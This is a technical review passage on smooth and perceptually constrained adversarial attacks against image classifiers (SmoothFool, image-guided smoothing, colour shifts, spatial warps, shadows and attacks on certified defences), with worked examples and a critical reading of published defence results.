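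In a photograph of a bird against a clear sky, SmoothFool might add a soft tint that covers the whole frame and continues across the bird's outline. The image-guided attack by Zhang and colleagues would also change the sky evenly, but its perturbation can change abruptly at the outline and vary as finely as the feathers inside it. A blur leaves the tint nearly intact. The image-guided perturbation can contain plenty of high frequencies where a viewer is unlikely to notice them, so there is no particular reason to expect a filter to affect the two perturbations alike.

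### Measuring roughness with a blur

Dabouei and colleagues define the roughness of a perturbation r as

Ω(r) = ‖r − r∗h‖²

where h is a blur and r∗h is the blurred perturbation. A smooth perturbation hardly changes when someone blurs it, so its Ω is small. With a 3×3 average as the blur, a checkerboard of +ε and −ε has a roughness of about 0.79ε² per pixel, while a uniform shift has none. In their experiments h is a Gaussian blur, which gives the most weight to the nearest pixels, with a standard deviation of one pixel.

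Ω also depends on the perturbation's size, since doubling the perturbation quadruples Ω. Dabouei and colleagues therefore also report Ω/‖r‖², which is roughly the share of the perturbation's energy that lies in the fine detail the blur removes. Both numbers are useful because an attacker can lower the ratio by adding a large smooth component without reducing the fine detail.

The field has not settled on a measure. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, found no established one and proposed

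T(r) = −∫ e^(−α) |C_α(r) − r| dα

where C_α is a blur of strength α. This is close to Ω, but it averages over many strengths of blur, and a higher value means a smoother perturbation. They compared attacks limited by different ℓp norms, with p between 1 (the sum of absolute changes) and 2, after adjusting each attack so that it cut the model's accuracy to a third. Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about p = 1.4. Some of that rise may be an effect of size, because the formula does not divide by the size of the perturbation, and an attack limited by the ℓ2 norm should need less ℓ2 size to do the same damage. They ran the attacks on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but did not test any filters, denoisers or detectors.

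### Moving along a blurred gradient

SmoothFool starts from an attack that looks for the smallest possible perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with a classifier that has two classes and a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, and that answers according to the sign of the score. The images with a score of zero form a flat boundary between the classes. The shortest way to the boundary runs along w:

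r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

A real network's decision boundary is curved, so DeepFool approximates it as flat around the current image, moves the image to that approximate boundary, and repeats until the predicted class changes. With more than two classes, it moves towards the nearest of the approximate boundaries. Finally, it multiplies the perturbation by 1.02 to push the image just past the real boundary. On two ImageNet classifiers, DeepFool's perturbations were 13 and 25 times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method.

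SmoothFool aims for the same boundary but approaches it from a different direction. In each round it runs DeepFool to find a nearby boundary point x_p. At that point it computes w, the gradient of the new class's score minus the gradient of the original class's score. It then blurs w with a filter g and moves the current image x along the blurred version until it reaches the flat approximation:

r = [ w·(x_p − x) / w·(g∗w) ] · (g∗w)

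The expression in square brackets is a single number, so r has the same shape as the blurred gradient. The numerator is the change in score that the attacker needs, and the denominator is the change from adding g∗w once.

A row of four pixels is enough to show the drawback. Let w = (4, 0, 4, 0) and let the required change in score be 1. Let g replace each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, counting the last pixel as next to the first.

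- Without the blur, w·w = 32, so r = w/32 = (0.125, 0, 0.125, 0). Its ℓ2 norm is 0.177.
- The blurred gradient is (4/3, 8/3, 4/3, 8/3), and w·(g∗w) = 32/3. Dividing gives r = (0.125, 0.25, 0.125, 0.25), with a norm of 0.395.

Both perturbations raise the score by 4 × 0.125 + 4 × 0.125 = 1. The smooth one is more than twice as large. Its biggest changes fall on the two pixels with zero weight, where they don't affect the score.

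If h is the same three-pixel average, Ω is 0.028 for both perturbations, and only the ratio Ω/‖r‖² falls, from 0.89 to 0.18. In this example, smoothing removes no fine detail and only adds a larger uniform shift. The fine detail remains because a three-pixel average reverses the fastest alternating pattern instead of just weakening it. A Gaussian blur does not do this, and absolute roughness does fall in the measured results below. Shifting all four pixels by 0.125 would have been better, with the same effect on the score and no roughness. Its norm of 0.25 is still larger than the 0.177 of the unblurred solution, which is by definition the smallest perturbation with that effect.

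Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 255. Suppose a smooth perturbation adds 12 grey levels to two neighbouring pixels with values of 240 and 250. The brighter pixel can rise by only 5, so ordinary clipping leaves a change of 12 next to a change of 5, creating a sharp edge in the perturbation. SmoothFool's SmoothClip procedure instead reduces the excess in small steps, using the blur g to spread each correction over the surrounding pixels.

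### What smoothness cost in size

The table compares DeepFool with SmoothFool when g has a standard deviation, or blur width, of 2 pixels. Both attacks fooled the undefended networks on more than 99.9% of images.

| Network and dataset | ℓ2 norm, DeepFool | ℓ2 norm, SmoothFool | Ω/‖r‖², DeepFool | Ω/‖r‖², SmoothFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.23 | 2.32 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
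| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.04 |

SmoothFool does produce smooth perturbations. On ResNet-18, detail that a one-pixel blur removes accounts for about 7% of the energy in its perturbations, compared with nearly all of the energy in DeepFool's.

Dabouei and colleagues write that the smooth perturbations are only 1.8 times larger than DeepFool's. That is about right for MNIST and ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 their figures give a factor of 7.6 for ResNet-18 and 8.4 for VGG-F. For ResNet-18, the norm is 0.21 for DeepFool and 1.60 for the smooth perturbations. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, these norms correspond to changes of about one and seven grey levels per value. The defences were tested only on CIFAR-10, so this difference in size matters when interpreting those results.

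SmoothFool also worked with much wider blurs. It succeeded on every image at widths up to 8.4 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 19.3 on ImageNet. At a width of 32.8 on CIFAR-10, which is wider than the image, it still succeeded on half of them. A blur that wide flattens the perturbation, so for those images adding one well-chosen constant to each colour channel was enough. A uniform shift is inefficient, but these networks do fail when it is large enough. Success varied widely by class. At a width of 100, the attack fooled VGG-F on 52% of birds and 6.5% of automobiles.

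A more obvious design is to run an ordinary attack with Ω added to its objective as a penalty. Dabouei and colleagues tried this as a baseline, and it did far worse than SmoothFool, which chooses a smooth direction from the start. On ImageNet, the baseline fooled the two networks on only 58% and 63% of images, its perturbations were more than eight times as large as SmoothFool's, and it took at least 20 times as long.

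### SmoothFool against defences

The defence tests used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Four of the six defences were adversarial training, each using a different kind of example: fast-gradient examples, PGD examples, examples from an ensemble of networks, and SmoothFool's own perturbations at blur width 1. The other two were the denoiser HGD and MagNet, which screens inputs and rebuilds them. The table gives the percentage of images fooled. The iterative attack repeats the fast gradient sign step, and the colour-shift attack tries up to 100 random changes of hue and saturation.

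| Defence | DeepFool | Iterative gradient | SmoothFool, width 1 | SmoothFool, width 3 | SmoothFool, width 5 | Colour shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on fast-gradient examples | 15.6 | 32.6 | 58.6 | 70.7 | 78.0 | 64.5 |
| Training on PGD examples | 12.3 | 21.0 | 57.2 | 67.3 | 72.8 | 61.4 |
| Ensemble training | 14.0 | 18.7 | 54.5 | 62.8 | 73.6 | 62.2 |
| Training on smooth examples, width 1 | 37.2 | 22.8 | 11.5 | 42.9 | 53.4 | 21.0 |
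| HGD | 11.2 | 9.3 | 43.7 | 57.2 | 66.2 | 46.9 |
| MagNet | 8.9 | 10.7 | 46.4 | 65.5 | 52.6 | 25.1 |

The iterative attack succeeded on 9.3% of images against HGD, while the smoothest version of SmoothFool succeeded on 66.2%. This agrees with Sharma and colleagues' ImageNet result that HGD had no measurable effect on low-frequency perturbations.

SmoothFool's success against MagNet, however, peaked at width 3 and then fell. Dabouei and colleagues attribute the fall to smoother perturbations being larger, since a large enough change moves an image away from the natural images that MagNet has learned. They give the same explanation for the colour-shift attack's weak results, since random hues produce unnatural images such as blue apples.

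Training on smooth examples helped most at the scale used in training. At width 1 it cut the attack's success rate to 11.5%, from 57.2% for the PGD-trained network, but at width 5 the rate was still 53.4%. Dabouei and colleagues infer that the frequencies in the training examples determine what the network learns to resist. The DeepFool column fits this, because the network trained on smooth perturbations was much easier to fool with fine ones than the other adversarially trained networks were. The colour-shift column fits less well. Colour shifts are about as smooth as a perturbation can be, yet only 21% of them fooled this network, a third of the rate for the other three.

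Dabouei and colleagues conclude that smoother perturbations are more likely to get past a defence. The numbers in the table rise from left to right across the SmoothFool columns for every defence except MagNet. This reading of the table has two problems.

One limitation of this experiment is that the perturbations were computed on an undefended network and then tested on a defended one. The paper's heading calls the defences white-box, but the text says that the attacker had no knowledge of them. An attacker who adapted to the defences might have done as well with noise as with smooth perturbations.

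The other problem is that SmoothFool's perturbations grow as the blur widens, so its three columns are in order of size as well as smoothness. At width 2, between two of the tested settings, the average norm was already 1.60, against 0.21 for DeepFool. A denoiser that removes 80% of a perturbation leaves far more behind when the perturbation is seven grey levels than when it is one. The table gives no size for the iterative attack, so it doesn't show whether HGD coped with that attack because its perturbations were rough or because they were small.

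DeepFool is a particularly weak point of comparison because it stops just beyond the boundary of the undefended network, and any retraining moves that boundary. SmoothFool also stops as soon as the network's answer changes, so its success does not come from a wide margin on the original network. But a perturbation seven times as large, whatever its shape, can easily shift the scores of a different network too.

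Testing a noisy perturbation with a norm of about 1.6, and a smooth one no larger than the noisy ones, would have separated the explanations. Later researchers have been more careful about perturbation size. *AdvAD* (2025) treats the robustness of attacks as comparable only when their perturbation budgets are close, so it leaves attacks without a budget out of its defence tests. It also predicts that the version of its attack with extremely small perturbations will be easy to defend against.

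The colour-shift attack is a partial control, and it suggests that the size of the perturbation matters. It picks colours at random and uses no gradient, yet it got past HGD on 46.9% of images, slightly more often than SmoothFool at width 1. Large, smooth changes apparently don't need much precision to get past HGD. But the colour shifts are both large and smooth, so they can't show whether size or smoothness is responsible.

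In a separate test on ImageNet, Dabouei and colleagues did hold one measure of size fixed, by scaling every perturbation so that its largest change was 16 grey levels. They tested perturbations computed on one network against another. From VGG16 to ResNet-101, the success rate was 12.6% without smoothing, 15.8% at width 5 and 20.7% at width 10. From VGG16 to Inception-V3, it rose from 8.9% to 15.3%. Two other kinds of blur gave similar gains.

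This is better evidence, but perturbations with equal peaks can have different ℓ2 norms. In a noisy DeepFool perturbation, a few pixels reach the maximum and most are far below it, while in a smooth one, the pixels around the peak are nearly as high. So the smooth perturbation probably still had the larger ℓ2 norm after scaling. Sharma and colleagues' comparison was cleaner in this respect, because both their smooth and ordinary attacks were built to use the whole ℓ∞ budget.

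Universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on most images, also needed to be larger when they were smoother. At the best setting, smoothing raised their success on each of five networks by about 5 to 7 percentage points, but on three of the networks success fell when the smoothing width increased from 5 to 10. Dabouei and colleagues attribute the drop to the cap on the largest change, which stops a very smooth perturbation from being large enough to work.

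### Smoothing guided by the image

Zhang and colleagues borrowed their reasoning from digital watermarking, the practice of hiding a signal in a picture. Texture and contours can conceal a strong signal, but even a weak one is visible on a flat background. A perturbation that is smooth in flat areas and unconstrained elsewhere should therefore be harder to see than one of the same size that follows a fixed rule across the whole picture.

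They treat the image as a graph in which every pixel is a node. The link between pixels i and j has a weight w_ij, which is the product of two factors. One is large when the pixels have similar colours, and the other is large when they are close together. In practice, only nearby pixels are linked. Two adjacent pixels of blue sky have a strong link, while two pixels on either side of the bird's outline have a very weak one.

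The smoothing, called Laplacian smoothing, takes a rough perturbation z and looks for the r that minimises

(α/2) Σᵢⱼ w_ij ‖r̂ᵢ − r̂ⱼ‖² + (1 − α) ‖r − z‖²

where r̂ᵢ is the change at pixel i divided by the square root of the total weight of that pixel's links. The first term penalises differences between strongly linked pixels. The second keeps r close to z. A value of α near 1 gives heavy smoothing, and Zhang and colleagues used 0.95 on MNIST and 0.997 on ImageNet. The solution is a linear function of z, which they rescale so that smoothing a constant perturbation leaves it unchanged.

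For example, a row of four pixels might have grey levels 50, 50, 200 and 200, with a link of weight 1 between the two dark pixels, another between the two bright ones, and none across the edge. If z = (3, 1, −2, −4) and α = 0.95, the smoothed perturbation is about (2.03, 1.97, −2.97, −3.03). It is almost flat on each side and jumps by nearly 5 at the edge, where the picture already jumps by 150. An ordinary three-pixel average would pull the two middle values closer together, to 0.67 and −1.67, making the change across the edge more gradual.

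The attack that they modify comes from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). In the untargeted form that Zhang and colleagues use, it searches for the perturbation that minimises

λ‖r‖² + max(0, y_t − max_{i≠t} y_i + m)

where y_t is the score of the correct class, y_i are the scores of the others, and m is a margin. The second term vanishes once some wrong class leads by m, after which the attack works only on making r smaller. The weight λ balances the two, and the attack tries several values of it for each image.

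Zhang and colleagues use a latent variable, z, rather than adding the roughness term to this objective. Adding the term would have been simple, but they argue that because it links each pixel only to its neighbours, information about smoothness would take many iterations to spread across the image, and each iteration needs a pass through the network. In their attack, the optimiser adjusts z without restriction, the attack smooths z in full to get r, and only r goes into the image and the objective. Every perturbation the attack tries is therefore already smooth in the way the image is. Because the smoothing is linear, the gradient for z is just a smoothed version of the gradient for r.

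Solving for r slows the attack. With 50 steps of an iterative solver per smoothing, the modified attack took 205 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 47 seconds for the original.

They also tried a shortcut, which they call "quick and dirty", that runs PGD with an ℓ2 budget and smooths the gradient at each step. On flat parts of an image, the smoothed gradient can point in a very different direction from the original, and the attack then needs more distortion (the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation) to succeed. On MNIST, where images have large black areas, the average distortion rose from 1.71 to 3.36.

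### Smaller and smoother at once

The latent-variable version surprisingly produced less distortion than Carlini and Wagner's original attack. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the classifier InceptionV3, both attacks succeeded 99% of the time, but smoothing reduced the average distortion from 4.91 to 3.00. On a second network, distortion fell from 9.84 to 5.99 and the success rate from 99% to 98%. Zhang and colleagues write that, as far as they know, this is the first time smoothness has come without a trade-off. They suggest this is because the image guides their smoothing, whereas earlier methods smoothed every picture in the same way.

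The original attack had not found the smallest perturbation, so this result is consistent with the four-pixel example, in which the smooth perturbation had to be larger. PGD without smoothing succeeded on every image with an average distortion of 1.80. Zhang and colleagues also noticed this, and suggest that the optimiser in Carlini and Wagner's attack handles the size term badly.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that smoothing itself lowers the minimum distortion. As long as α is below 1, the smoothing can be undone exactly, so every perturbation r corresponds to some z and the change of variable rules none out. It does affect which perturbations the optimiser reaches in a limited number of steps, and here it evidently led to better ones. When Zhang and colleagues added smoothing to PGD, which was already efficient, the distortion rose from 1.80 to 2.10 and the success rate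 fell from 100% to 96%. They used the cruder form of smoothing, so the test is imperfect, but it gives no sign that an attack that already works well can be made smooth without worsening its results.

### Magnifying a faint perturbation

Anyone can see a perturbation by subtracting the original image and amplifying what remains. A viewer normally has only the altered image, so Zhang and colleagues devised adversarial magnification, which needs no original:

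mag(x) = (x − μ(x)) / (βσ(x) + (1 − β)σ_Ω)

Here μ(x) and σ(x) are the average and standard deviation around each pixel, σ_Ω is the standard deviation of the whole image, and β is 0.8. The subtraction removes the slowly varying content, and the division then strengthens what is left in flat areas relative to textured ones. If the whole image has a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, the divisor is 10.8 in a patch of sky with a local deviation of 1, and 50 in a textured area with a local deviation of 50. A change of one grey level comes out more than four times as strong in the sky as in the textured area.

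In their example, magnification exposed the perturbations of several standard attacks, and the pattern of one universal perturbation was recognisable. The smoothed adversarial image, when magnified, looked like the magnified original. They demonstrated this on one chosen photograph and did not ask a panel of viewers to judge a larger set.

They did compute a visibility score for all the ImageNet examples, using most apparent distortion, which an earlier comparison of fifteen such measures had found closest to people's judgments. The smoothed attack scored better on 93% of images, and most of the exceptions were images where both perturbations were barely visible. Its smaller average distortion must explain part of this. Shape clearly also contributes, since on some images the smoothed perturbation was larger than the original attack's and still scored as less visible.

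Zhang and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could find statistical traces that a person misses. Bonnet, Furon (who was also on Zhang's team) and Bas (2020) took up the question in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*. They found that a detector for hidden messages caught 94.5% of images from Carlini and Wagner's attack at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but they did not test the smoothed version.

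### After a bilateral filter

Two further experiments tested whether these perturbations were harder to defend against. In the first, the defender put a bilateral filter in front of InceptionV3, and the attacker computed perturbations without knowing about the filter. The filter averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, so it smooths flat areas and keeps edges. In the second, the attacker had full access to an InceptionV3 adversarially trained on single-step attacks. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the average ℓ2 distortion of successful images in brackets.

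| Attack | No defence | Unknown bilateral filter | Adversarial training, full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100 (1.80) | 100 (5.14) | 100 (3.89) |
| PGD with smoothed gradient | 96 (2.10) | 95 (5.13) | 69 (7.86) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99 (4.91) | 82 (4.75) | 95 (6.43) |
| Carlini–Wagner, smoothed | 99 (3.00) | 68 (2.91) | 75 (6.22) |

After the filter, the smoothed version of Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 82% for the original, so the less visible perturbation was easier to defeat. It was also smaller, whereas SmoothFool's smoother perturbations were larger, so size and smoothness changed together in both cases.

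The two PGD attacks are better matched in size, with average distortions of 5.14 and 5.13. The one without smoothing did slightly better, at 100% compared with 95%. So at about equal size, smoothing gave no advantage against this filter, at least in its cruder form.

When Zhang and colleagues count only images with a distortion of at most 5, the smoothed attack succeeds on 67% and the original on 50%. They argue that the original's additional successes are too visibly distorted to be of practical use. This is a fair point about visibility, and it makes the smoothed attack the better of the two under a strict limit on distortion. The comparison is weaker evidence about the filter, because the original attack was adding more distortion than necessary before anyone applied a filter.

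The results against adversarially trained networks also differ from SmoothFool's. On ImageNet, with nearly equal distortions of 6.22 and 6.43, the smoothed attack succeeded 75% of the time and the original 95%. On MNIST, the smoothed attack succeeded more often, 99% of the time compared with 93% for the original. SmoothFool fooled adversarially trained networks far more often than noisy attacks did, but its perturbations were low-frequency and much larger, and its attacker had no access to the defended network. An image-guided perturbation need not be low-frequency, so it may not exploit the same weakness.

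It is a little odd that a bilateral filter hurts a perturbation that is already smooth over areas of similar colour, because the filter averages over those same areas. The filter was also very mild, with a spatial standard deviation of half a pixel. In a flat area, this gives the central pixel about 62% of the weight. Even a faint checkerboard there would keep a third of its amplitude, compared with a ninth under a plain 3×3 average.

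The more likely explanation is that the filter could restore the correct class without removing the perturbation. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues set the margin m to zero, so the attack kept the smallest perturbation that changed the answer. An image that close to the decision boundary can return to its correct class after any small disturbance, including the filter's effect on the photograph's own fine texture. PGD, with its fixed budget of 5, was far less vulnerable to this because it used nearly three times the distortion it needed without a filter. Running the smoothed attack with a positive margin would test this explanation, though the perturbation would be larger and perhaps more visible.

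## Visible changes of colour, shape and light, and perceptual limits on them, 2018 to 2026

SmoothFool and the image-guided attack both search for small perturbations. From 2018, other researchers dropped that requirement and made changes that a viewer might well see but would take for an ordinary feature of the photograph, such as a tint, a slightly different outline or a shadow. Such an image can be far from the original in any norm, so a defence designed for perturbations with small norms does not cover it.

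"Visible but plausible" is harder to define than a norm. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) distinguishes unrestricted attacks, which may change an image in any way that leaves its class clear to people, from perceptual attacks, which produce images that people cannot tell from the original. Many colour and lighting attacks fall between the two. A blue-tinted street looks different beside the original, but someone who sees only the tinted version may notice nothing odd, so the results of a viewer study can depend on whether the viewers saw the original.

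### Tints, warps and shadows

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, describe each pixel by its hue (position on the colour circle), saturation (strength of colour) and value (brightness). Their attack adds one constant to every hue and another to every saturation, and leaves the values alone. The attacker chooses only two numbers, but the change can be very large. For example, an orange-brown pixel with red, green and blue levels of 200, 100 and 50 becomes 50, 200 and 100 when its hue moves a third of the way round the circle, so its red level falls by 150.

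Two pixels of the same colour always change by the same amount, so the perturbation is flat wherever the photograph is flat and changes abruptly only where the photograph's colour does. Zhang and colleagues needed a graph of linked pixels to get a similar property. The colour-shift attack that Dabouei and colleagues compared with SmoothFool is of this kind. The result can be quite conspicuous. In one example from *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020), the search for a saturation shift ended at zero saturation, which made the photograph black and white.

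The stAdv attack, which Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced, moves pixels instead of recolouring them. Each pixel p of the new image has a displacement (Δuₚ, Δvₚ), and takes its value from the displaced position in the original. If that position falls between pixels, the attack takes a weighted average of the four around it. The full set of displacements is called a flow field. The attacker chooses the field that minimises

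L_adv + τ · Σₚ Σ_q √( (Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)² )

where q runs over the neighbours of p, L_adv falls as the target class gains on the others, and τ sets the balance. The second term is the total variation of the displacements. It is zero if every pixel moves by the same amount, so shifting the whole picture costs nothing, even though a shift of one pixel can produce a large ℓ2 norm.

A smooth flow field can produce a perturbation that isn't smooth. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 50, 50, 200 and 200, with more pixels at 200 to the right, and each pixel takes its new value from 0.2 pixels further right. The second pixel becomes 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 80 and the others stay the same, so the perturbation is 0, 30, 0, 0. A warp changes pixels mostly where the image has edges, and Xiao and colleagues found that the flow was also strongest near the edges of the main object. The resulting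 perturbation may be rather rough by the measures used for SmoothFool. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) applies a flow field to an image's colour information.

In 2022 Zhong and colleagues used shadows to fool classifiers of traffic signs. Their attack darkens everything inside a polygon on the sign, roughly as a real shadow would, and searches for a position that changes the classifier's answer. Unlike a natural-looking patch, the shadow dims the surface beneath it rather than covering it. Nearly all of the abrupt change lies along the shadow's outline. For example, a square shadow 50 pixels wide that darkens a flat grey surface by D has a total variation of 200D, compared with 5,000D for a checkerboard of +D/2 and −D/2 over the same square. A blur would soften the outline but leave the interior dark.

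### Warped images against defences and viewers

Xiao and colleagues computed warps against undefended networks and tested them on adversarially trained ones. On CIFAR-10 the warped images fooled those networks 30 to 49% of the time, compared with 5 to 23% for the fast gradient sign method and Carlini and Wagner's attack. On MNIST the rates were 28 to 50% for warps and at most 9% for the other two attacks.

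All of these networks had trained on examples with a limited ℓ∞ norm, so their training had not included warps. Laidlaw and colleagues' results suggest that this explains much of the difference. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on ℓ∞ examples classified 49.0% of images correctly under an ℓ∞ attack and 4.8% under stAdv. A network trained on stAdv examples scored 53.9% under stAdv and 0.1% under the ℓ∞ attack. Warps are therefore not especially hard to resist after training on them, and pixel noise is just as effective against a network trained only on warps.

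A 3×3 averaging blur restored the accuracy of two CIFAR-10 networks on warped images to 45% and 50%. Xiao and colleagues compare this with about 70% for fast-gradient examples and about 80%, a figure from a separate study, for Carlini and Wagner's. The blur probably does less against a warp because a displaced edge stays displaced when blurred. When Xiao and colleagues included the blur in their warping attack, stAdv, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time. They note that Carlini and Wagner had found the same for their own attack, so an attacker who knows about the blur does not need a warp.

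Xiao and colleagues also had 93 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, make 2,740 judgments on 600 attacked images. For each judgment, a participant saw an original and its warped version side by side for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. Participants chose the warped version 47.01% of the time, with a margin of 1.96 points; guessing would give 50%. Xiao and colleagues call the images almost indistinguishable from natural ones. That seems fair, but 50% falls outside the margin, so viewers could probably pick out the original slightly more often than by chance.

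The images shown to viewers came from an attack on an undefended ImageNet classifier. The tests of adversarial training and blurring used MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, which viewers were not shown. The study therefore does not establish that the warps that got past defences were also hard to see.

### How a smooth change obtained a robustness certificate

A certified defence gives an answer together with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change it. Ghiasi and colleagues produced large, smooth changes that made certified classifiers give wrong answers and issue certificates for them. They call the method the Shadow Attack, although it does not imitate a cast shadow with an outline. Where PGD has a budget, the Shadow Attack has three penalties. For a perturbation δ, it maximises

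L(x + δ) − λ_c C(δ) − λ_tv TV(δ) − λ_s Dissim(δ)

- TV is based on the total variation of δ, and keeps the perturbation smooth.
- C is the average absolute change in each colour channel, squared and added up over the channels. The attack needs it because total variation ignores a constant shift, so without C the whole picture could change colour at no cost.
- Dissim measures how far the changes to red, green and blue differ from one another. A low value means that pixels become lighter or darker but keep roughly the same colour balance.

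In a simpler version, the attacker uses one array for all three colour channels, which makes the Dissim penalty zero and the perturbation δ grey. None of the penalties is a hard limit, so δ can have a very large norm if it is smooth and colourless.

The main target was randomised smoothing, a defence that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. In the usual version, if a share p of the noisy copies receives that answer, the certificate covers every image within an ℓ2 distance of

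R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations. In practice p is a cautious estimate from a finite number of copies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, the certified radius R is 0.64.

To get a large certified radius for a wrong answer, the attacker needs most noisy copies of the image to receive the same wrong class. The Shadow Attack therefore averages its loss over 400 noisy copies, a form of expectation over transformation. On CIFAR-10 it tries every wrong class and keeps the best result, but on ImageNet it tries only ten to save computation. Among images for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer, the three-channel version always found an adversarial example, and the grey version found one 98.5% of the time. The table gives the average certified radius; a larger radius means a stronger guarantee.

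| Dataset | Noise σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images received larger certified radii on average than natural ones. This is true on CIFAR-10, but only barely true on ImageNet at the lowest noise level. At the two higher noise levels on ImageNet, the attacked images received clearly smaller radii, perhaps because the attack tried so few classes. They still received certificates for wrong answers.

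All of these certificates were true. In one example, the smoothed classifier labelled an attacked image of a black swan as a hook, with a large certified radius R. This means that the classifier gives every image within R of the attacked one the same label. If it labels the original photograph correctly, the attacker must have changed the image by more than R. The certificate rules out a small change from an image with a different label, but not a large change or an ordinary classification error.

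The certificate would be good evidence of an untouched input only if every change larger than R were obvious to a person. These radii are far too small for that, because a smooth change can exceed them long before anyone would notice it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by three grey levels gives an ℓ2 norm of about 0.65, equal to the attacked images' average radius at σ = 0.50. Shifting every value in a 224×224 ImageNet photograph by one grey level gives a norm of about 1.5, larger than every average in the table.

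Smoothness helped the attack mainly by making a large change less conspicuous. The certificate depends on the vote among noisy copies. Ghiasi and colleagues varied the penalties and showed how the images changed, but they did not test whether a rough perturbation of the same norm would produce an equally large certified radius. They also relied on sample images, not a study with viewers, to judge that the attacked images are often less noticeable than ordinary adversarial examples.

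A second target, CROWN-IBP, certifies against ℓ∞ perturbations by calculating how much each layer's outputs could change. To find images that would be certified with a wrong label, the attack reused the part of the training loss that rewards tight bounds. For certificates covering 8/255, about 33% of attacked CIFAR-10 images received a certified wrong label, averaged over eight large models. Only about 29% of natural images received a certified correct label. At 2/255, the paper's table implies that about half of the attacked images received false certificates, but its text gives roughly 15%.

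### Limits based on colour and on network features

If an ℓp norm is a poor guide to visibility, an attacker or defender can replace it with a measure closer to human vision. Zhao, Liu and Larson did this with colour in 2020. According to *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025), their attack, PerC-AL, adds up the colour difference ΔE between the original and altered images at every pixel and includes this sum in the objective it minimises.

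The colour difference comes from CIEDE2000, a standard formula that accounts for how well people tell colours apart. It divides a change in colour strength, called chroma, by 1 + 0.045C, where C is the average chroma of the two colours. The divisor is 1 for a grey and 3.7 for a vivid colour with a chroma of 60. The same change in chroma therefore counts for much less on a bright red car than on a grey road, and an attacker can make large changes in red, green and blue levels where the formula gives them little weight. The sum treats each pixel separately, so a checkerboard and a smooth patch of colour can have the same score, and the limit does not by itself make the perturbation spatially coherent.

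Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS instead, without the learned weights of the original version. Their stronger attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack or LPA, maximises

L(f(x̃), y) − λ · max(0, d(x̃, x) − ε)

where x̃ is the altered image, d is the LPIPS distance and ε is the limit. The penalty is zero within the limit and grows in proportion to the excess beyond it. If the result exceeds the limit, the attack increases λ tenfold and starts again, and finally moves any image that is still outside back within the limit. A second attack, perceptual PGD or PPGD, takes steps that raise the classifier's loss as much as possible for a given change in the LPIPS features. Neither attack includes a term for smoothness. Later attacks on purifiers have also used an LPIPS limit.

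The matching defence, perceptual adversarial training, trains a classifier on images made by a faster version of LPA. Laidlaw and colleagues hoped that one broad limit would cover many kinds of attack the defender had not anticipated. They tested this on 100 ImageNet classes with five other attacks: ℓ∞, ℓ2, stAdv, a recolouring attack that generalises uniform colour shifts, and an attack on the frequency coefficients that JPEG stores. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. "All five" counts an image only if the classifier got it right under every one of the five attacks.

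| Training | Clean images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | stAdv | Recolouring | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| On ℓ∞ examples | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| On ℓ2 examples | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| On stAdv examples | 77.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 65.3 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| On recoloured examples | 90.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
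| On perceptual examples | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

The networks trained on warps or recoloured images resisted their own attack best and failed against almost everything else. Perceptual training did less well on each of those two attacks but reached 32.5% accuracy on all five attacks together without having trained on any of them, though it lowered accuracy on clean images by 16.5 points. It therefore transfers to coherent changes that the defender did not anticipate, but LPA still fooled the network on nearly every image (last column).

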